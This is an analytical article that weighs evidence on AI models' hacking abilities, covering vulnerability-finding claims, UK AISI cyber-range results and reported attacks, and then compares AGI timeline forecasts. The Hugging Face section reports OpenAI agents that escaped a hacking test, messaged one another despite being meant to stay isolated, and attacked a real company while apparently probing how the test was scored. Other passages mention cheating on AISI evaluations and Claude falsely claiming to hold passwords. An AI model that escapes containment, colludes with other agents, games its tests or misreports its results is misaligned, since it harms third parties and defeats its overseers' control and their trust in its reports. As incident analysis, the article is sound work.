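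Carlini and colleagues also tested whether models could write exploits for the flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from websites. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. These are successful attempts, not 181 different flaws, and Mozilla had already fixed all the flaws in the next version of Firefox. Attacking the engine is also easier than taking over a computer through the whole browser, which has further defences. But the newer model did far better at the same task, and because the test started from known flaws, the gain wasn't due to finding better ones.

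### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers don't know about. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before others had similar models.

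Outsiders could check very little of this at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws had not been fixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues described a few examples, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For some of the others, they published a hash, a short code calculated from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed, but this won't show that the flaw is real or severe.

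Anthropic published more numbers on May 22. The first five rows of the table come from its update, and the last two come from its disclosure page, as quoted by Openwall (2026), a security project that runs mailing lists.

| Stage | Flaws | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws in open-source software | 23,019 | the model |
| Rated high or critical | 6,202 | the model |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 | six outside security firms, sometimes Anthropic |
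| Found to be real | 1,587 | the same people |
| Found to be real and high or critical | 1,094 | the same people |
| Reported to maintainers, any severity | 1,596 | Anthropic |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | the maintainers |

These checks are good evidence that most of the flaws rated high or critical are real, but weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 reports, but in May, only 69% of the flaws that proved real (1,094 of 1,587) deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove both real and serious, which assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones.

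A security firm and a maintainer can also mean different things by a "real" flaw. At curl, 41 of OSS Scanner's 45 findings (91%) described a real problem, almost the same share as in Anthropic's May figures. But the maintainers considered only five of the 45 to be vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated nearly all 45 as low severity, so maintainers should confirm a larger share of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated critical. How much larger is unclear, because most of the maintainers' verdicts aren't public.

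The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number of fixes. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He was right that readers had to take most of the claims on trust. But fixes take time, and overloaded maintainers would have fixed few of the flaws by May whether or not they were serious, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the low count is weak evidence against Anthropic.

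The number of fixes was still low about five months after the launch, when VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public record. By then Anthropic was claiming 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 appeared in the record. Of those, maintainers had fixed 202, and 245 had been withdrawn. A count of "vulnerabilities found" should leave out withdrawn findings, though they aren't necessarily false alarms.

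Some of the flaws are now public, so anyone can examine them. AhnLab's *ProjectGlasswing Disclosure Vulnerability Security Update Advisory (Anthropic)* lists flaws in the web server nginx, the social network software Mastodon and the image-processing program ImageMagick, among others. It is therefore well established that Mythos Preview finds new flaws in important software, but the claim that it has found thousands of severe ones still depends mostly on Anthropic and the firms that checked its reports.

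### Could a cheaper model have found the same flaws?

After the May scan of curl, Stenberg (2026) called the hype around Mythos Preview "primarily marketing" in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. He saw no evidence that the model found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had. But curl's developers had already made 200–300 fixes after scans with those tools, so Mythos Preview had fewer easy flaws left to find. A fair comparison would have run every tool on the same version of curl from before those fixes.

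The scan was not exhaustive either. By mid-June, curl had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the release that would fix the one from Mythos Preview, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Some of the others may have been known before the scan. An engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, found one of the others in a week-long review that listed 22 issues.

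A commenter on Stenberg's post, doragasu, went further than Stenberg, writing that "much cheaper models can find the same bugs". Anthropic had already conceded part of this. In its April post, quoted by skybrian (2026) in *Claude Mythos preview*, Anthropic called existing models, including other companies', "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities" but much less effective at creating exploits. It also said that Mythos Preview finds more flaws, and more severe ones. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, also write that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks concerned Anthropic most.

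Anthropic's own tests partly support the critics, because a cheaper model matched a more expensive one at finding simple crashes, though both did far worse than Mythos Preview at finding the most dangerous ones. Carlini and colleagues ran the three models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control of the program). Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cheaper model, and Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers and only one in tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest tiers and took full control of ten programs.

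A small model may also recognise a flaw when shown the few lines that contain it, but that is a much easier test than searching a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. Two models each recognise nine of the ten, so both score 90% on the flawed functions alone. But the first model also raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe functions, and the second on only 0.1%. On the whole program, the first model reports 999 false alarms along with its nine real flaws, while the second reports only about ten.

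Searching also means working out which pieces of code to consider together. The OpenBSD flaw depended on two mistakes, neither of which would normally have caused harm alone. A person who selects the right code for a small model has already done some of this work.

The critics may still be right that a cheap model is good enough if the harness narrows the search for it. Anthropic's harness has the model rank a program's files by how likely they are to contain a flaw, then starts a separate agent on each file in that order. Each agent reads the code and runs the program to check for suspected flaws. A final agent filters out reports that are wrong or trivial. Someone could use a cheaper model in the same way.

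The comparison should then be the total cost per confirmed flaw. Anthropic says the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could know in advance which run would succeed, so the search took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 40, each cost roughly $500, not including the cost of checking it. A cheaper model would need to find flaws of similar severity for less, including the cost of checking its false alarms.

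### The burden on maintainers

Accurate reports can be harder to handle than slop, because maintainers can't ignore them. In late May, Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending nearly all his time checking them, writing fixes and preparing advisories. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could rest. Since late October it has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more people can help, even though this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

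AI tools do some of this work. They often supply a program that triggers the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts of writing a good report. They also suggest fixes, but most of OSS Scanner's suggestions for curl needed more work by people. Its reports were very long, and many described problems that no user had ever encountered. After the maintainers had worked through all 45 reports, Stenberg wrote that curl might leave the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

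## Can AI systems carry out attacks on computer networks?

AI systems can now take over simulated company networks without human help, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. Nobody has yet shown that they can do this reliably while a security team is trying to stop them. The criminals known to use such systems mostly exploit old, basic weaknesses, but faster and more cheaply than before.

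To attack a network, an attacker has to find a vulnerability, get in, work out how the network is arranged, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and reach something valuable. An agent with a 95% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps, and one try at each, has about a 19% chance of completing them all. Real agents can retry, but a high score on separate tasks, such as those in Cybench, is still weak evidence that a system can carry out a whole attack.

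### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI systems can carry out whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

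AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of AISI's two cyber ranges, which are simulated attacks. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

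| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | no |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | no |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | no |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 3 successes versus 6 about a quarter of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved. AISI also later updated GPT-5.5's result from 2 of 10 to 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the earlier figure.

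AISI warned that its ranges "lack security features that are often present, such as active defenders and defensive tooling". The models also faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company, and they started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

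### How fast are the tasks getting longer?

AISI also estimates time horizons for security work. Its tasks are self-contained, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to compare old and new models. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

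In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends.

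By a rough calculation, a time horizon that started at Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025 and doubled every 4.7 months would reach about 40 minutes by April 2026. But Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and did the same for the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

AISI doesn't call this a new trend yet, because the results from two models could reflect a one-off jump. Its tasks are also too short to measure the size of the jump. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and a model that solves nearly all of them may be able to complete longer ones. The lengths of the six longest tasks are uncertain, because AISI had few human timings for them.

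The 4.7-month estimate for the earlier models is more robust. Leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's software tasks. The METR-based figure is only partly independent confirmation, because the two organisations use different tasks but many of the same models.

The estimate also depends on the token limit. AISI's attempts on the ranges used up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the estimate's limit, and newer models gain the most from a higher limit. A later AISI study found that raising token limits changes how fast AI appears to be progressing. In July, AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could make some scores too high.

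### A harder network without a planted route

AISI has since built a series of harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has much stronger security than The Last Ones. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate zones for office work, administration and research, and automated protection on its machines. The designers planted a route to the goal in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. The models were told only which administrator's credential to obtain.

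Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere above about 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The five-hour time reported in headlines was for the fastest of the 12 runs.

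Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI hadn't expected any model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. The institute had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. So even specialists who test these models for a living underestimated them again after trying to correct for their earlier caution.

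The miss is less clear because a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though still no passwords. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same access and failed anyway, so the mistake doesn't explain why the newer models did better. But the newer models might have failed without the extra access, and AISI's forecast was about a network without this flaw.

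Other conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and no security team was watching. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. This reasonably describes what the models can do on this range, since a larger budget or a better harness might help them do more. But the results don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies.

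### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The company said that AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results.

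Outside researchers, including the security specialist Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses an attacker used, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Without them, outsiders couldn't confirm the attacks or learn much about defending against them. Anthropic didn't name the victims either.

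The 80–90% figure is especially hard to check, because Anthropic could see only what the hackers did with Claude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic saw 100 hours of work, of which Claude did 85, and that the hackers did another 50 hours without Claude. Claude's share of the whole campaign would then be 57%.

Later tests make the campaign more plausible but don't confirm the percentage. No publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, even though that range has no defenders. This fits Anthropic's description of people making the main decisions and counts against headlines that called the campaign fully autonomous. Models from late 2026 need much less help, but their abilities are weak evidence of what Claude did in 2025.

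### The attack on Hugging Face

The evidence from July 2026 is much stronger. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

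METR's separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

This matters for forecasts because Hugging Face was a working business, not a network built for a test. Nobody had planted a route for the agents or told them to attack it. OpenAI's admission also went against its own interest, which makes it stronger evidence than a claim in a product launch. OpenAI says the attack did not involve GPT-6 Astra, the then-unreleased model that later solved Zero Energy.

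One successful attack shows that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would work. This one used hundreds of agents and an AI company's computing power, which a criminal might not be able to afford. It is also unclear how many other companies would have kept the agents out.

AISI also disclosed that some agents took action against real people and organisations while it was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. This is further evidence that agents can act against real targets, though by itself it is weaker evidence of how well they would do against a target that defends itself.

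### What criminals are doing with AI

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers use software that connects an AI model to ordinary hacking tools, so the model can plan a step, look at the result and try something else. Some attacks shut down services or gave the attackers a foothold. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that, according to the NCSC, the attacks exploited old weaknesses and the tools gave attackers no new abilities. The attacks had instead become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

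Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch counted 8,105 machines running these tools. Some of those machines may belong to defenders, because many of the tools began as legitimate products for testing a company's own security. The count also doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

People can repeat claims about an attack with more certainty than the original source had. In late November an attack disrupted services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the government hadn't identified the tools or finished its investigation. Within days Engadget was calling it "an AI-powered hack". That may prove correct, but for now the attack is weak evidence of what AI can do. Even if the use of AI is confirmed, its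 role could have been anything from producing a well-written email to carrying out the whole attack as an agent.

The NCSC also forecast that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028. (Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays.) ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* loosely reported this as repeated AI-powered attacks within two years, probably by hostile states. A single such attack by criminals would fulfil the NCSC's forecast but not ITPro's version.

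### What "High" and "Critical" ratings show

OpenAI rates its models' hacking abilities under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it wrote for deciding what safeguards each model needs. A model is "Critical", the level above "High", if it meets either of two conditions, as OpenAI explains:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human help.
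- It can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Some of OpenAI's ratings are precautions. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, though it had no definite evidence that it had. In August OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and in September it said that Astra had reached that threshold. It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol the same rating, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

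A company's statement that it can't rule out a capability is much weaker evidence than test results that demonstrate it. The company might be unable to rule it out because the model did very well, or because the tests were too easy to establish whether the model has the capability. The High rating in February was a precaution, so the move to Critical in September doesn't measure seven months of progress.

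OpenAI sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. A frightening rating brings the company publicity, but it also requires safeguards that make the model less useful to some customers. It is hard to say which incentive is stronger, so outside tests are more helpful than guesses about OpenAI's motives.

The outside tests partly support OpenAI's rating. AISI thought the Astra models' behaviour on Zero Energy was consistent with a Critical rating. Given only a goal, the models ran experiments and built their own tools to reach it, which is close to the second condition. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, found that the model's successes "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

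These results conflict only if "hardened" means the same thing in both. Zero Energy had strong security with some protections missing, and Irregular may have used a stricter standard. A model counts as Critical if it meets any one of OpenAI's conditions, so a Critical model may not be able to find serious new flaws in many of the world's best-protected systems.

### Alert defenders and other open questions

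AI models can now combine the skills tested in separate hacking exercises into an attack, though a sceptic could reasonably have said in 2025 that they couldn't. In the Zero Energy case, they succeeded without a route planted by the organisers, and in the Hugging Face case, they succeeded outside a simulation.

Sceptics also thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their point that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of security benchmarks. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it also makes the capability more credible, because two companies had built models that could do similar things.

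There is still reason to doubt that AI systems can succeed against alert defenders. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tests of avoiding detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though it was clearly better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An attacker who gets better at breaking in but not at hiding will do well mainly against unmonitored networks. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said that the Zero Energy results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

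Many organisations don't have such a team, or have one that doesn't work at night. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra, started at six on a Friday evening, would finish at about half past nine on Saturday morning. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks on their own. This is his expert judgement, and neither he nor the sceptics have measured that share.

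Safeguards are a temporary obstacle. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, and a criminal using the public version would have to get past them. But anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones at security tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap stays the same, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra at these tasks between January and April 2027.

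Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to fix the network isolation in Zero Energy and to test models from both outside and inside the network. AISI has also said it will add active defenders to its ranges. The most useful test would include a human security team that doesn't know when an attack is coming, and professional human attackers targeting the same network for comparison. The sceptics would be right about well-defended companies if the team stopped nearly all the models but few of the human attackers. If the models got through as often as the human attackers, that objection would fail too.

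## How can forecasts with different dates be compared and combined?

Two AGI dates are comparable only if they refer to the same event under the same conditions and are the same kind of statistic. The best-known current dates are based on different criteria for success, and some depend on conditions that people omit when quoting them.

The Forecasting Research Institute put an AGI question to LEAP, its panel of experts and superforecasters, in April and May 2026. AI Impacts' newest survey came out in September 2026, but the 1,580 researchers answered it in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Metaculus dates are from July 2026, and the first row of the table uses estimates that AI Futures Project published in August.

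| Forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, "automated coder" | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | about May 2028, if only technical limits slow progress |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes several tests, including a conversation test and a school mathematics exam | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including a physical one, assembling a model car | October 2032 |
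| AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence" | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| LEAP, AGI | Most panelists agree that a commercial system outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

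Many of these dates are compatible. An AI company could replace its programmers in 2028 even if no machine could assemble a model car until 2032. But the last two rows seem to conflict. AI Impacts' event is harder than LEAP's because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, yet its median is eight years earlier. LEAP's panelists may have allowed extra time for their colleagues to agree that AGI had arrived, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

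The date for the automated coder comes from a simple model of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. AI Futures Project assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed AI provides, doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI now makes the companies' engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

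The model's inputs are uncertain enough to move this date a lot. If AI were making engineers only 1.2 times as fast, the date would be May 2029. If the extra speed were doubling every 3.6 months, as AI Futures Project infers from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought the group's full model was too confident, so he lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

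*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a newer update from AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The intelligence explosion is a later and much larger event than the automated coder, so the title does not imply a seven-month change to the date in the table. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi disagrees with the group about a third event, AI that can fully automate AI research. He puts the chance of that in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under.

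### What LEAP's condition does

LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The date is easy to misquote as the year by which experts think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

| Year | Chance of AGI by then if it arrives before 2100 | Chance of AGI by then |
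|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

This imaginary expert's overall chance of AGI therefore reaches 50% after 2050, in the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). On a straight line between the last two rows, that would be about 2057 or 2058.

The calculation is only approximate, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 95% chance and a conditional median of 2060, another gives 80% and 2035, and a third gives 50% and 2050. The median answers are 80% and 2050, but no expert gave both. Finding the panel's true median chance of AGI by 2050 would require calculating that chance for each expert and then taking the median.

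AI Futures Project's forecasts instead assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. If a reader thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out an automated coder before 2030, Halstead's 60% becomes 45%. Two people could therefore agree about the technology and still give different dates because they disagree about politics.

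### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asks others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task. In the newest survey, however, the date for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks.

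Sarma and colleagues say the date for occupations is late because the question requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts defines full automation of labour as the point when machines "could be built" to do the work, whether or not anyone uses them. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large. Anyone who quotes only 2042 or only 2098 is therefore reporting the effect of the question's wording as well as what researchers believe.

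Forecasts also depend on the format of the question. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, and others for its chance of happening by a particular year. Sarma and colleagues report that the choice of format can shift the median by 10 to 15 years, even when the event is defined the same way. The organisers then turn a few numbers from each person into a smooth curve and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement, so the published median depends partly on the analysts' choices.

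Under a looser definition, AGI can count as already existing. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought such a system already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The survey was small, and these percentages are shares of people, so their 66% total is not a probability of AGI by 2031.

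The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake with LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. But the question was what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best match among three scenarios. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of panelists, like a party's predicted share of the vote, and not the probability that progress would be rapid.

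Two experts with very different beliefs could both have answered 23%. Suppose one gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects every panelist to judge the outcome correctly. The expected share of panelists choosing "rapid" is then 23%. The other gives rapid progress only a 10% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 16% to choose it if it doesn't. Her expected share is (0.1 × 90%) + (0.9 × 16%), or about 23%.

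Readers pointed out the error, and by December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as a share of panelists. Its researchers defended the question because they can score a forecast of the panel's vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but the institute could also have asked for each expert's own probability. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures.

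Critics also complained that the three scenarios had no option for very little progress. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. An expert who expected much less would still have had to treat "slow" as the best match.

A later study by the institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities did ask for probabilities. According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, the study's 69 economists gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance on average. The two studies had different participants and questions, so the nine-point drop from the LEAP survey's figure doesn't mean that experts became less confident.

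### Do better scores lead to useful work?

Matching definitions removes only some of the disagreement. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares named forecasters on a single event, the automation of most cognitive labour, and their dates still differ. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

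One reason is that some forecasters, like Eli Lifland, treat benchmark gains as better evidence of progress towards AGI than others, like Ege Erdil, do. The median expert in LEAP expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030 but, assuming AGI arrives this century, doesn't expect it until 2050. Someone who thinks the steps between those two milestones are small can accept the first forecast and still expect AGI sooner.

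Lifland's side can cite evidence from outside programming. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. For tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI's success rate on most such tasks will reach 88–97% by 2030. The improvement was broad and steady, which makes it less likely that developers were just tuning their models to a few famous tests.

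Customers are also paying for the better models. AI Futures Project finds that the leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year. But AI Futures Project expects revenue growth to slow, and companies can buy AI tools before they know how to profit from them.

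Erdil's side can reply that Mertens and colleagues counted answers of "minimally sufficient" quality to tasks that suit a language model. A job also includes dealing with people, checking work and deciding what to do next. In the coding studies, AI similarly raised the number of commits much more than the number of software releases.

Job cuts have also come more slowly than predicted. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), only 14% reported that this had happened, although 39% now expected it in the following year. This is good evidence that companies overestimated how soon they would cut jobs, but weaker evidence about how useful AI is, because a company can use AI to produce more with the same staff.

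In *The AI expectations gap*, Anthropic economists Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared 10,980 American adults with 1,334 Anthropic employees to find out which beliefs separate optimists about AI from everyone else. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the other adults. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

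The two groups still had similar views about what AI progress would lead to. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Their main disagreement was therefore about what AI will be able to do and how much time it will save. This may not be true of economists, who often question the link itself. In the study that Futurism describes, economists expected 59.3% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2030 under rapid progress, down from 61.9%. That would be a large fall by historical standards, but most people would still have jobs even though AI could do years of research in days.

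### Will AI speed up its own development?

Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will help build better AI, which will help even more with the next model, and so on. A one-off speedup would bring AGI forward by a few years at most, but one that compounds could bring it forward by decades.

Suppose that developing a new generation of models takes 12 months, and that AI then cuts the time by 20%. If this happens only once, each later generation takes 9.6 months, and ten generations take about 98 months. If each generation cuts the time by a further 20%, the third takes 7.7 months, the fourth takes 6.1, and all ten take about 54. The first two generations take the same time in both cases, so early speedups are weak evidence that the process will compound.

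The best evidence for compounding comes from the AI companies. According to Anthropic's figures, summarised in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI did 1% of the company's research and development work without close human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. The paper also cites some tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

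Anthropic used its own models to rate this work, and outsiders can't check the ratings. A constant bias in the ratings wouldn't explain the rise, but the 26% may include the easiest parts of the work, and research moves only as fast as its slowest necessary step. The newsletter writer therandomarchivist reports, in a piece titled *2027*, that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases. That suggests the effect isn't confined to Anthropic, although Pichai was describing his own company.

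Sceptics also have evidence from inside a company: the data on OpenAI's internal tasks that Ramez Naam cites. If AI were already compounding its own progress, we would expect the length of the internal tasks that models can complete to grow faster, but it grew much more slowly than METR's trend. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Limited computing power would also slow any compounding.

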